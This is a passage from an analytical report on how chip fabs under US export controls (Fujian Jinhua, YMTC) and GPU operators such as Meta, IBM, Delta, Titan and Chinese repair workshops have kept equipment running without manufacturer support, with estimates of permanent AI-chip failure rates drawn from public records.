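YMTC had plenty of warning. In 2018, analysts at Samsung Securities quoted by Bloomberg reported growing concern that Tsinghua Unigroup, then YMTC's parent, might be next after Jinhua. In July 2021, two American lawmakers urged the government to put YMTC on the Entity List. Jinhua, by contrast, had received deliveries from Applied Materials until at least 20 September 2018, less than six weeks before the ban. YMTC very likely stocked up on parts, but nobody has published the size of its stock. The prospectus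 still lists purchases of key machines and spare parts among the things a change in trade policy could disrupt.

Less is publicly known about other Chinese fabs. SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020 and still makes advanced chips, but public accounts don't describe which of its tools lost support or how it repaired them. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, buys refurbished lower-end scanners from ASML, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal (2026). But CXMT isn't on the Entity List, and these purchases are evidence of continued access to ASML more than of local repair skills.

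Used machines are also a source of parts, but they are getting harder to buy. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026) reported in August that spending on AI data centres had lengthened the wait for new chip-making equipment and that used equipment was becoming scarce too. An operator that planned to strip used machines for parts would have to compete with ordinary buyers.

Local suppliers have improved a great deal since Jinhua's time. A Chinese industry association official told Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) that dozens of domestic firms now make key equipment for every step of the process. He represents those firms, and making a tool is different from making one that performs well in volume production. Figures in Tom's Hardware's article suggest a more uneven picture:

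| Type of tool | Chinese-made share |
|---|---|
| Removing the light-sensitive coating | Over 80% |
| Etching, for less advanced chips | About 50–60% |
| Depositing thin films | 20–30% |
| Lithography | Under 5% |

YMTC was fortunate to make flash memory. *长江存储IPO，会是“王者归来”序章吗* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains that once flash makers began stacking layers, competition shifted from lithography towards deposition, etching and bonding. Chinese companies could therefore supply most of the kinds of American tools that YMTC most needed to replace. A company making advanced processors depends much more on its scanners, so it would probably cope less well than YMTC if its toolmakers withdrew.

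YMTC is now trying to bring suppliers closer to its Wuhan fabs. Seventeen semiconductor companies have signed projects nearby worth more than 6 billion yuan, covering equipment, materials and components (DIGITIMES, 2026, *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs*). *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) reports that YMTC plans to buy up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth fab from Chinese suppliers, which would leave at least 30% to come from abroad. YMTC's advanced flash production still depends on foreign tools (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*). The equipment plan is for a new fab, so it doesn't show that YMTC can make parts for the foreign machines it already owns.

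### Attempts to copy ASML's machines

In October 2025 several outlets reported that a Chinese company had broken an ASML scanner by taking it apart and had then asked ASML to repair it. Asia Times quotes the source, Brandon Weichert, an editor at the American magazine The National Interest, who said that ASML's technicians found the damage when they arrived and that the company had been looking for a way around restrictions on newer machines. TechSpot and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025) both rely on Weichert's account, and nobody has named the company.

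Even if the story is true, it shows only that one group of technicians couldn't put one scanner back together. Such a failure is also more likely to reach the press than a success, because a fab that dismantled a scanner, learned what it wanted and reassembled it would have no reason to call ASML or tell a journalist.

Chinese work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is better documented. This newer process uses light of a much shorter wavelength than the scanners in Chinese fabs do. EurAsian Times, relaying a Reuters investigation, describes a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers and built an EUV prototype. About 100 recent graduates reverse-engineered components from EUV and older deep-ultraviolet machines, and the project bought older ASML machines second-hand.

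China's reverse-engineered prototype of an EUV chipmaking tool was assembled from many unrelated parts and has not made a single chip, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of the parts may have come from surplus sales and online spare-parts markets, according to TechSpot. An article on the defence-analysis site War on the Rocks argues that there are important limits on what engineers can learn from physical access to such equipment.

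Copying a whole scanner is much harder than maintaining one, though, because a repair team only has to replace what has failed. A copy needs every part to work together, including lenses that took their makers decades to perfect. The EUV project's failure to make chips therefore doesn't show that its team would fail at repairs. The team has worked with deep-ultraviolet components and has bought parts on the open market, and both would be useful to a fab that had lost ASML's support.

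### Why the outcomes differed

| | Fujian Jinhua | YMTC |
|---|---|---|
| Support stopped | 30 October 2018 | 12 October 2022 |
| Production at the time | Pilot line | Volume production |
| Who withdrew | American toolmakers, ASML and UMC | Mainly American toolmakers |
| Stock | Materials for four to five months; parts unknown | Unknown |
| Chinese toolmakers | Few | Many, except in lithography |
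| Output afterwards | Reportedly ended by March 2019 | Continued, at an unknown yield |

The two cases differ in too many ways to attribute the result to any one difference. A comparison within YMTC is more informative, because the company is the same and the toolmakers' engineers were absent throughout. YMTC kept its existing lines going, but Huxiu says the controls interrupted its expansion and its development of new technology. Weak demand in 2023 also slowed the expansion, but the pattern is consistent with what happened at Jinhua. Installing and tuning tools seems to depend on the toolmaker more than running them does.

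The time needed to qualify replacements suggests how large a parts stock a working fab needs. Suppose a fab wants to keep 80% of its tools running for two years, until Chinese replacements are ready. By the stock formula for perfect swapping, it needs

s = 2r − 0.22

spares of the limiting part per machine, where r is the part's annual failure rate. At a rate of 10% a year it needs no spares, because 82% of the tools will still work after two years. At 50% it needs 0.78 per machine, and at 100% it needs 1.78. Buying that many of one cheap part is easy for a company that can raise billions of dollars, provided it has picked the right part.

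A third case may eventually provide better evidence. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department sent letters to Lam, Applied Materials, KLA and other companies restricting shipments to two plants run by Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026). The restrictions cover materials as well as tools, and a lack of materials reportedly stopped Jinhua. But Hua Hong is an established manufacturer, and Chinese suppliers now offer far more than they did in 2018. No account of the effect on the two plants' output is public yet.

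## How often do AI chips fail, and how many of the failures are permanent?

The evidence best fits a permanent failure rate of roughly 1% to 3% a year for AI chips, though the servers that hold them break down more often. AI companies publish far more about failures than chip factories do, but almost all of their figures count interruptions to computing jobs, and no large operator seems to have published how many chips it had to discard. Yearly failure rates calculated from public records range from under 1% to more than 1,000% per GPU, mainly because operators count different events.

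### The Llama 3 run

Meta's log of the Llama 3.1 405B training run is probably the best-known failure record, and Epoch AI derived its 17% annual failure rate from it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, reports that the job on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, plus 47 stops for planned maintenance or changes of settings. Meta attributed 148 of the unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory packaged with each chip.

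Those 220 interruptions give the often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year:

16,384 × 54 / 365 = 2,424 GPU-years

220 / 2,424 = 0.09 failures per GPU per year

Epoch AI's figure is higher because it counts all 419.

The 9% figure counts every interruption blamed on a GPU or its memory as a dead chip, so it is almost certainly too high. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and automated systems handled the other interruptions. These systems can take a suspect GPU out of a job but can't replace it, and some GPUs work again after a reset. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the "faulty GPU" category also includes errors on NVLink, which connects the GPUs in a server. One bad chip can also stop a job several times before anyone finds it.

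The count also misses GPUs that failed in idle servers or that Meta removed during planned maintenance, because they never caused an unplanned interruption. Adding Meta's smaller GPU categories, such as faults in on-chip memory, raises the rate to 11%. But the overcounting is probably much larger than the omissions, so 9% is a reasonable ceiling for this cluster.

The paper's percentages don't match its counts. It lists the 148 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 is 35% of 419. The counts add up to 419 while the percentages add up to only 95%, so the percentage is probably the mistake. The paper also gives the share of interruptions caused by all GPU problems as 58.7%, when the correct share is 64%.

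Network cards, drives, power supplies, chassis, expansion boards, processors and ordinary memory together interrupted the job 21 times, about a tenth as often as GPUs and HBM. The GPU is therefore the part most likely to limit how long a cluster lasts without a supplier, especially since most of the other parts have several manufacturers.

Earlier training runs had much higher rates. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports that Meta recorded more than 40 interruptions in two weeks while training its OPT model on 992 A100 GPUs, a rate of more than one per GPU per year. It also reports one or two GPU failures a week among the 384 GPUs used to train another model, BLOOM, or 14% to 27% of them a year. These clusters were small and the records short, so chance and early problems with new equipment may explain part of the difference.

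### Meta's 32,000 GPUs

The later Meta job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, on about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. They don't state how many GPUs each server held, but their list of causes names HBM3, the type of memory on the H100, and H100 servers usually hold eight. On that assumption the rate is

2.3 / 1,000 × 365 / 8 = 0.105 interruptions per GPU per year

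or about 10%. The log lists 678 interruptions, which would take about 74 days at this rate. The table compares the causes with those in the Llama 3 log.

| Cause | Llama 3: interruptions | Llama 3: yearly rate per GPU | 32,000 GPUs: interruptions | 32,000 GPUs: yearly rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 6.1% | 50 | 0.8% |
| HBM | 72 | 3.0% | 155 | 2.4% |
| PCIe devices (GPUs and drives) | Not listed | – | 122 | 1.9% |
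| On-chip memory | 19 | 0.8% | 8 | 0.1% |
| Numerical errors | 6 | 0.2% | 37 | 0.6% |
| Communication timeouts | 7 | 0.3% | 61 | 0.9% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 1.4% | 36 | 0.6% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 2.2% | 48 | 0.7% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 1.3% | 42 | 0.7% |
| Drives | 3 | 0.1% | 30 | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 43 | 1.8% | 89 | 1.4% |
| Total | 419 | 17.3% | 678 | 10.5% |

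Faulty GPUs and HBM together caused 205 of the 678 interruptions, a rate of 3.2% per GPU per year, which is about a third of the Llama 3 rate. HBM became the leading cause of interruptions only because the faulty-GPU rate fell by almost 90%, while the HBM rate fell slightly.

The 3.2% may leave out some broken GPUs because Meta filed some GPU errors under PCIe, the connection between a server's main processor and its other devices. That category also includes the storage drives with the firmware bug. If every PCIe interruption had been a GPU fault, the combined rate would be 5.1%.

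Meta quickly isolates suspect GPUs, which can lower the interruption rate while raising the number of GPUs removed, so fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean fewer discarded chips.

Salpekar and colleagues also state that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, or 29% per GPU per year. That is nearly three times the rate on 32,000 GPUs, at which a 100,000-GPU job would fail only about every 50 minutes. They call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and they don't explain why the rate is so much higher. One possible reason is that a cluster of that size has to span several buildings, which adds network equipment. Another is that newly installed servers fail more often. If GPU and HBM faults still caused 30% of interruptions, they would occur at about 9% per GPU per year, the same as in the Llama 3 run.

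### When a "failure" is not a broken chip

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, recorded 38,236 explicit failures on 9,600 GPUs in three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. That is about 16 failures per GPU per year. The cluster still spent 97% of its time on useful training, so it must have recovered quickly from nearly all of them.

Companies also classify similar faults differently. A communication timeout happens when GPUs stop exchanging data and the software stops waiting for them. Meta's Llama 3 log lists the cause of these timeouts as unknown, while *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on the training of another family of language models, gives them as an example of hardware trouble.

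Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces a ByteDance classification of failures in which GPU memory errors made up 38.9% of the total and GPUs that lost connection to their servers made up 2.0%. A GPU that loses connection is more likely to be dead than one with memory errors, but the cause can also be a loose connector.

### What a university supercomputer recorded

The Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois has the most detailed public record of individual GPU errors. *Story of Two GPUs*, the latest study of that record, by Cui, Patke and colleagues, compares A100s with the newer H100s using two and a half years of data and 11.7 million GPU-hours. H100s account for only 2.1 million of those hours, or 240 GPU-years, a tenth of the exposure in the Llama 3 log. If 1% of H100s failed permanently each year, a sample that size would contain two or three such failures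 on average, far too few to measure the rate well.

An earlier version, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), reports 63,253 errors over 855 days on Delta's 848 older GPUs (A40s and A100s), or about 32 per GPU per year.

| Error | Count | What it usually takes to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error that the GPU failed to contain | 38,905 | Reset or staff intervention |
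| Memory-management error | 18,876 | Often a fault in the user's program or the driver |
| NVLink error | 2,987 | Reset or staff intervention |
| Control-processor error | 2,136 | Reset or reboot |
| Memory row replaced by a spare | 95 | Reset |
| No spare row left | 35 | Reset; staff replace GPUs that repeat it |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 32 | Spare row, or a reset if that fails |
| GPU no longer reachable by the server | 31 | Reset or staff intervention |

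A single GPU produced 99% of the errors in the first row, or about three-fifths of all errors on the machine. In one case, an error of this type generated more than a million log entries over 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to how many chips are bad.

The control processor handles housekeeping tasks on the GPU. When it stops responding, the GPU almost always becomes unusable, but it works again once staff reset it or reboot the server. In one incident, recovery took 23 hours. Amazon's cloud division recommends turning the processor off to make GPUs more stable, which an operator could do without Nvidia's help.

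#### How spare memory rows absorb errors

GPU memory stores data in rows of cells, with extra bits for checking. The GPU can use these bits to correct an error if one bit in a group changes by accident, but if two change, it can only detect the error.

The GPU then replaces the damaged row with a spare, which is called row remapping. It also does this after two correctable errors at the same address. The change takes effect when staff reset the GPU. The A40 and A100 can remap up to 512 rows, whereas earlier Nvidia GPUs could retire only 64 sections of memory. Each spare belongs to a particular bank of memory, so one bank can run out while others still have spares.

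When a memory bank has no spares left, the A100 and H100 can instead end the program that was using the damaged address and stop using that part of the memory, while the rest of the GPU continues to work. Cui and colleagues found that the two mechanisms together kept the GPU working after about 71% of uncorrectable errors. The other errors left it unusable until a reset.

Only 95 row remappings occurred on Delta's 848 GPUs in 855 days, so most of the GPUs used none of their spare memory rows. Uncorrectable errors affected six GPUs, and four ran out of spare rows in at least one memory bank. Most of these errors occurred while staff were still testing the machine, and the staff probably replaced the affected chips afterwards. This looks like a few defective chips rather than a fleet wearing out. Spare rows are already on the chip, so using them doesn't require a supplier.

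#### From errors to dead chips

The 848 GPUs accumulated 1,986 GPU-years. If all six GPUs with uncorrectable errors had to be replaced, the permanent failure rate was 0.3% a year. If the 31 events in which a server could no longer reach a GPU were also separate dead chips, it was 1.9%. Many of those events were probably loose connections, so the true rate is likely in between, unless staff replaced GPUs for reasons not recorded in the error log.

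Delta's users ran its GPUs less heavily than a company training a large model would. The A100s were busy about half the time and the A40s about 40% of the time. Other machines may also differ from Delta in their hardware or workload, so *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) combined data on 10,693 GPUs from Delta and two other supercomputers.

Cui and colleagues concluded that GPU memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU's hardware, whereas HBM caused more interruptions than anything else at Meta. The two findings are less contradictory than they seem, because the Delta comparison excludes uncontained memory errors, which came from very few GPUs, and counts many hardware errors that a reset would clear. Meta was also using a newer type of memory under heavier load.

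### IBM's "2 to 5% a month"

*ReviveMoE*, a paper written mostly by Huawei researchers, cites a rate of 2–5% of servers having hardware failures each month. Its source is *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), which reports that an average of about 2% of the servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed each month over two years, and 5% in the worst case. Quoting this as a range makes 5% sound like a normal month. About 22% of servers would crash at least once in a year at 2% a month, compared with 46% at 5% a month.

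Vela's servers hold eight GPUs each, so if every crash had killed one GPU the rate would be

2% × 12 / 8 = 3% per GPU per year

But IBM counted only crashes, so its figure leaves out GPU faults, corrupted HBM and power problems that slowed a server or spoiled its results without crashing it. It also includes crashes caused by ordinary server memory, which IBM's staff could replace themselves.

The main cause of the crashes was failure of the baseboard, the circuit board that holds a server's GPUs. NVLink faults were less common. In both cases IBM had to take the system out of the cluster, and the vendor usually had to repair or replace it. One bad board can thus put eight working GPUs out of use. If no crashed server returned to service, the cluster would lose about a fifth of its GPUs in a year, though few of the chips themselves had failed.

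Many other faults on Vela needed no replacement parts. The most frequent was a PCIe link that dropped to a lower speed, and resetting the device fixed at least 95% of these cases. Sometimes the failure of a minor part disabled expensive ones. A faulty power card made one server reduce the power to its GPUs, which slowed a 768-GPU job to about a third of its normal speed until staff found the problem.

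### "Three years at most"

A much more pessimistic claim is that AI chips wear out within one to three years. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from a Princeton technology-policy centre, Kshirsagar writes that technical analyses have converged on this estimate. The only evidence he gives for physical wear is the opinion of an unnamed Google architect, who thought that GPUs in use 60–70% of the time would last one or two years, or three at most.

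Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the quotation through a Tom's Hardware article to a Twitter post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor. The post showed what looked like an interview in which the architect said "I think the lifespan will be three years at most" for heavily used chips. Goedecke suspects that the interview came from a service that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions, which would reward confident answers. The architect gave no failure data.

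Kshirsagar's argument also depends on obsolescence. He notes that Nvidia's newer GB200 runs AI models four to five times as fast as the H100, so a company may replace working chips with newer ones that are cheaper to run. That matters for how companies account for their chips, but an operator under sanctions would keep the old ones because it can't buy replacements.

The Llama 3 log is hard to reconcile with a three-year average life. If chips failed at a constant rate and lasted three years on average, about 800 GPUs would have failed permanently during the 54 days, almost twice the number of unplanned interruptions from all causes. But the chips were young, so the log doesn't rule out a sudden wave of wear-out in the third year.

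Older chips are better evidence on wear-out. Nvidia made the A100 from 2020 to 2024, and Goedecke reports that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud division claimed the division had never retired an A100 server. Google has claimed to have eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, running at "100% utilization". Both claims are evidence against a three-year limit, but neither includes a failure rate. Amazon could have replaced individual GPUs without retiring a server, and Goedecke notes that it might have a stock of unused A100s. Google's claim covers only TPUs that are still running, so we can't tell from it how many others have failed.

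Goedecke also quotes an anonymous commenter on the website Hacker News, who claimed that a university GPU cluster had lost less than 20% of its chips in six years. That would be at most 3.7% a year. This is weak evidence, though no weaker than an anonymous architect's guess. The best long-term data come from the Titan supercomputer.

### Blackwell returns

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has reportedly said that buyers return an unusually high share of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 that includes the B200 and GB200. There seems to be no public count of returns to check this against.

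Even an accurate return rate would differ from the annual rate of permanent failure, because Nvidia may repair a returned unit or find nothing wrong with it, and because returns tend to come early in a unit's life. Salamandra's developers, who began training before their cluster had entered normal service, thought its newness made faulty GPUs more likely. If 10% of a new fleet were returned in the first few months and 1% a year after that, applying the 10% figure to every year would greatly overstate the losses. But a buyer who was cut off before making those early returns would be left with the defective chips.

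The most useful public record of Blackwell chips in service is Lablup's, from a cluster in which 504 B200 GPUs trained a language model in 2025. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, and Nvidia's error codes identified ten of them as GPU faults, a rate of 13 faults per 100 GPUs per year. The standard remedy for all ten was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server, and none of the codes shows that a chip had failed permanently.

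Two GPUs that their servers could no longer reach were the most likely to have failed permanently. If both were dead, the permanent failure rate was 2.6% a year, but with only two events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 9.5%. If 10% of the cluster's chips had gone bad during the run, about 50 GPUs would have needed replacing. The cluster had only 24 spare GPUs, in three servers, so it would have needed quick deliveries to replace the rest. But the records may not include chips that failed acceptance tests before training began, so they don't rule out a high return rate for new deliveries.

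Lablup also examined which servers operators excluded from jobs over 73 days and 224 sessions. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the exclusions. Operators repeatedly excluded at least two of these three because they were slow, and Lablup warns that an exclusion does not necessarily mean a hardware defect.

### A range for permanent failures

The table lists the records that come closest to counting broken GPUs. Every figure except the one for Delta's memory probably includes many chips that later worked again.

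| Cluster | What the figure counts | Yearly rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | Interruptions blamed on GPUs or HBM | 9% |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions blamed on GPUs or HBM | 3.2% |
| IBM's Vela | Server crashes, assuming one dead GPU each | 3% |
| Lablup's B200 cluster | GPUs that their servers could not reach | 2.6% |
| Delta, A40s and A100s | GPUs unreachable or with uncorrectable memory errors | 1.9% |
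| Delta, A40s and A100s | GPUs with uncorrectable memory errors | 0.3% |

A permanent failure rate of 1% to 3% a year is a defensible estimate for a well-cooled cluster that is past its early failures. The lower end is above Delta's 0.3% because that figure covers only memory faults on GPUs that were idle half the time. The upper end is close to the figures from Meta and IBM, which include recoverable faults but miss some GPU problems. The Llama 3 rate of 9% is a suitable pessimistic case, particularly as Meta's 18-minute estimate for 100,000 GPUs implies about the same rate. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, 1% to 3% would mean 1,000 to 3,000 dead chips a year, and 9% would mean 9,000.

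The range covers only failures of the GPU itself, not working GPUs that can't be used because a baseboard or power system broke. IBM's experience suggests that these could outnumber the dead GPUs if the operator can't repair servers. No operator has published how many of its failed servers local technicians could have fixed without the vendor.

An operator that couldn't maintain its cooling system might also lose chips faster than any of these clusters did. Overheating can cause memory and NVLink errors, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, and Meta found that even the midday heat slowed Llama 3's training by 1–2%.

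Very little is known about how the failure rate changes with age under constant training. The oldest H100s are about four years old and Blackwell chips are younger, so it is too early to know whether either wears out in its fifth or sixth year. Operators could answer much of this now by publishing, for each year of a cluster's life, how many GPUs they removed, how many they returned to service after a reset or repair, and how many they scrapped.

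## How have operators kept GPUs running without replacements from the maker?

When GPUs in the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee began failing after Nvidia had stopped making them, the laboratory arranged its work around the unreliable ones. Chinese owners of banned Nvidia chips pay independent technicians to repair broken ones. Neither was completely cut off, and Oak Ridge had advice from Nvidia's engineers.

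### Titan's hidden defect

The Titan supercomputer had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one in each server, and ran from 2012 until August 2019. It had problems with faulty solder at the start. According to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*, the machine had a 92–93% completion rate in a 14-day series of stress tests, short of the required 95%.

*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports about one GPU failure a week once Titan was in service. The laboratory had projected one a day. One a week is 52 a year, or 0.28% of the GPUs.

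Failures began to rise in July 2015. Many were double-bit errors, memory faults that a GPU can detect but not correct. These errors stopped 47 jobs in the first two months of 2016, compared with 58 in the whole of 2015. The laboratory didn't realize how large the problem was until April 2016. At the peak, Titan was losing an average of 12 servers a day. If each had a dead GPU, Titan was losing GPUs at a rate of 23% a year.

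Engineers from Oak Ridge, Nvidia and Cray, the company that built Titan, did not find the cause until late 2016. *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* traces most of the failures to a resistor on the circuit board that should have been a sulfur-resistant type. The GPU chips were sound. Silver sulfide formed on the resistor until the circuit broke, permanently disabling the GPU. This could happen even to an idle GPU if current was flowing through the resistor, so leaving the GPUs idle but switched on would not have protected them.

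A failing resistor produced misleading symptoms, either memory errors or a GPU that its server could no longer reach. Healthy GPUs also have occasional double-bit memory errors, so Oak Ridge removed a GPU only after several of them. By then, one bad board could have ruined a number of jobs.

### Choosing which GPUs to replace

Technicians could not easily repair the resistor, so they replaced the whole GPU module instead. Nvidia no longer made the K20X, and its failure models had underestimated how many replacements would be needed. By early 2017 Oak Ridge had replaced about 8,500 GPUs. It then obtained more, some found and some newly made. By July 2017 it had replaced 9,500 and still had 9,188 old ones.

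Nvidia decided which GPUs to replace by using a model to predict which would fail next. The model used each GPU's age, past failures and position in the machine. Position mattered because it determined how hot a GPU ran. Heat was the main contributor to failures, and GPUs near the top of a cabinet failed sooner and more often than those lower down. The model was over 90% accurate when failures peaked, but its accuracy fell as the replacements went in. Chance may account for some of the peak accuracy, since flagging half the machine at random would catch about half of the failures.

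An operator under sanctions would have to build such a model itself, but it would already have most of the data because it knows where each GPU sits, how long it has run and how often it has failed.

### Steering large jobs towards the better GPUs

The replacements steadied the overall failure rate, but large jobs kept failing too often. The new GPUs were scattered through the machine, so a job on thousands of servers always included many old ones, and a single failure could stop it. Zimmer and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that the 9,500 new GPUs have one failure a day between them and the 9,188 old ones have five. Those are yearly rates of 3.8% and 20%. A job that uses a new GPUs and b old ones then runs, on average, for

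24 / (a / 9,500 + 5b / 9,188) hours

between failures. For a job on 4,000 GPUs this gives:

| Share of the job's GPUs that are old | Hours between failures | Failures per week of running |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 2.9 |
| A quarter | 27.9 | 6.0 |
| Half | 18.5 | 9.1 |
| All | 11.0 | 15.2 |

A job in which a quarter of the GPUs are old fails twice as often as a job with no old GPUs, so a minority of bad GPUs causes most of the failures.

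Oak Ridge considered reserving the new GPUs for large jobs, but that could have left servers idle, and the US Department of Energy judges the laboratory partly on how fully it uses its machines. Moving thousands of GPUs around the building was impractical, and old GPUs moved to hotter positions would have failed faster.

Oak Ridge changed the order in which Titan's scheduler assigned servers. The scheduler worked from a list, giving large jobs mostly servers near the top and starting from the bottom for jobs on up to 16 servers. In July 2017 the laboratory moved all the servers with new GPUs to the top. In a simulation based on a month of real jobs, this gave large jobs about 200,000 more hours a week on new GPUs, equivalent to about 1,200 GPUs running non-stop. Sending jobs that used no GPUs to the old servers added nearly 100,000 more hours, although Oak Ridge had not yet automated that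 step when Zimmer and colleagues wrote their paper.

The new order put each job's servers further apart on Titan's network, which could have slowed the jobs down. The laboratory timed seven programs on 4,096 and 8,192 servers, and only one, a supernova benchmark, seemed to run slower.

Jobs using at least a fifth of the machine had historically accounted for about 55% of the double-bit failures. Their share fell below 45% between August and November 2017 and to 32% between January and March 2018. Because the mix of jobs also changed in that time, the laboratory worked out which job each failure would have hit under the old list. These large jobs would have had 65% of the failures in September and 69% in October, compared with the actual 46% and 43%.

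Reordering can't help a job that needs the whole machine, and the large jobs' share of failures rose again in months when users ran many jobs on more than 10,000 servers. An AI company could use the same method by training on the more reliable half of its cluster and giving the other half smaller tasks, such as answering users' queries.

Titan's users adapted too. According to Wang and colleagues, some ran smaller jobs to avoid the bad GPUs, and some requested one or two extra servers so that a job could restart by itself after a failure. Among jobs on 10,000 servers or more, the share using GPUs fell from 58% in 2015 to 42% in 2016, then rose to 78% in 2017 after most of the replacements. Most of Titan's GPUs still worked in 2016, but scientists trusted them less for their biggest calculations, so a count of working GPUs would not have shown this drop in use.

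### Heat, position and age

Oak Ridge published the service record of every GPU that Titan used, more than 30,000. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers the 19,319 installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) failed. The first failure was a double-bit error in 3,093 of them and a lost connection to the server in the other 1,127.

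More GPUs would have failed if the laboratory had left them alone. It replaced 9,500, more than twice the number of first failures, so more than half of those it removed probably had no record of either fault. Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical research, accounts for these early removals by treating a healthy GPU that leaves the machine like a patient who leaves a study alive.

Titan's cabinets each held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered at the bottom. GPUs in the top cage failed earliest and those in the bottom cage lasted longest. Cabinets in the row nearest a wall, where heat probably escaped less easily, also did worse than those next to open space. Height within the cabinet affected lost connections more than memory errors. Where one kind of failure came early, the other usually did too, which is consistent with a common cause.

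Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that the risk of failure rose with distance from the cool air and was higher in the parts of the machine that the scheduler used to fit in small jobs. Min, Wang and Chen (2026), in *SSH-Net*, reanalysed the data with a neural network and again found the highest risk in the top cage. Both analyses use a GPU's position as a stand-in for its temperature, so they can't show how many months of life a GPU loses for each extra degree.

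Titan is also the source of the 30% yearly depreciation rate in the economic model GATE, but the public record suggests a much lower rate of physical loss. If more than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan's 18,688 positions in nearly seven years, Oak Ridge removed about 11,000, or roughly 9% of the installed number a year. That includes the thousands it removed as a precaution.

### Why the early years were a poor guide

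Lost connections were most common at an age of about three and a half years, and double-bit errors had a peak near the same age. Min and colleagues fitted the failure times with the type of curve used for the fuel pumps in the first section. The exponent was 1.5 for the pumps and about 5 for lost connections on Titan, so the risk of a lost connection stayed near zero for a long time and then climbed very steeply.

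Suppose that 20% of a fleet with this exponent has failed by the age of three and a half. The share that has failed after t years is then

F(t) = 1 − exp[−0.223 × (t / 3.5)^5]

| Age | Share failed |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04% |
| 2 years | 1.4% |
| 3 years | 10% |
| 5 years | 73% |

A constant-rate forecast made after two years would put the five-year loss at about 3%. A forecast based on Titan's actual early failures would have been similarly misleading. At the early rate of 52 failures a year, 260 spares would have seemed enough for five years, but they would have lasted 22 days at the peak rate of 12 a day.

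An estimated 1% to 3% of current AI chips fail permanently each year. The main reason to be careful with this estimate is that nearly all the data behind it come from clusters younger than Titan was when its GPU problems started. A GPU with the wrong resistor works perfectly when new, so neither acceptance tests nor a year of normal running would reveal the fault.

A hidden defect doesn't always cause failures at every site. The University of Illinois ran 4,228 K20X GPUs in its Blue Waters supercomputer, also built by Cray, and most came from the same manufacturing batch as Titan's. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*, by Bode, King and colleagues, reports that staff replaced only 123 of them, under 3%, in more than eight years. The paper doesn't explain the contrast with Titan. Silver sulfide forms when silver reacts with sulfur, usually from the air, so the air around Titan may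 have contained more sulfur, or Titan's GPUs may have run hotter.

### Making old parts last

Blue Waters also shows how to run a machine whose parts are out of production. Cray's technicians at first replaced any processor that seemed to have failed. When they tested the removed processors, most worked, and from 2017 they tried restarting the server first. The machine had 1,525 processor faults over its life, but the technicians confirmed only 140 broken processors. About two-thirds of the GPU faults also went away after a restart.

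Cray had stopped building the model more than five years earlier and no longer stocked parts for it, so it brought other customers' complete retired racks to Illinois for spares. Bode and colleagues expected these spares to last several more years. Disk drives were an exception. The original 2-terabyte drives were no longer on sale, so the staff installed 8-terabyte drives and left the extra space unused.

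GPU failures at Blue Waters rose modestly with age, then stayed level from 2018 to 2021. In 2020 the GPUs' workload fell sharply but their failure rate did not, so Bode and colleagues attributed the failures to age rather than use. If they are right, an operator under sanctions could not save many chips by running them less.

### China's repair trade

Workshops in China repair the Nvidia chips that the United States has banned from sale there. Around a dozen firms do this work, according to a July 2025 Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. The figure comes from two of the firms, both in Shenzhen, which repair mainly H100s but also A100s and other chips.

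| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier business | Repairing gaming GPUs for 15 years | Renting out GPUs |
| Began AI chip repairs | Late 2024 | 2025 |
| Repairs a month | Up to 500 | Up to 200 |
| Price per GPU | 10,000–20,000 yuan ($1,400–2,800) | About 10% of the original price |

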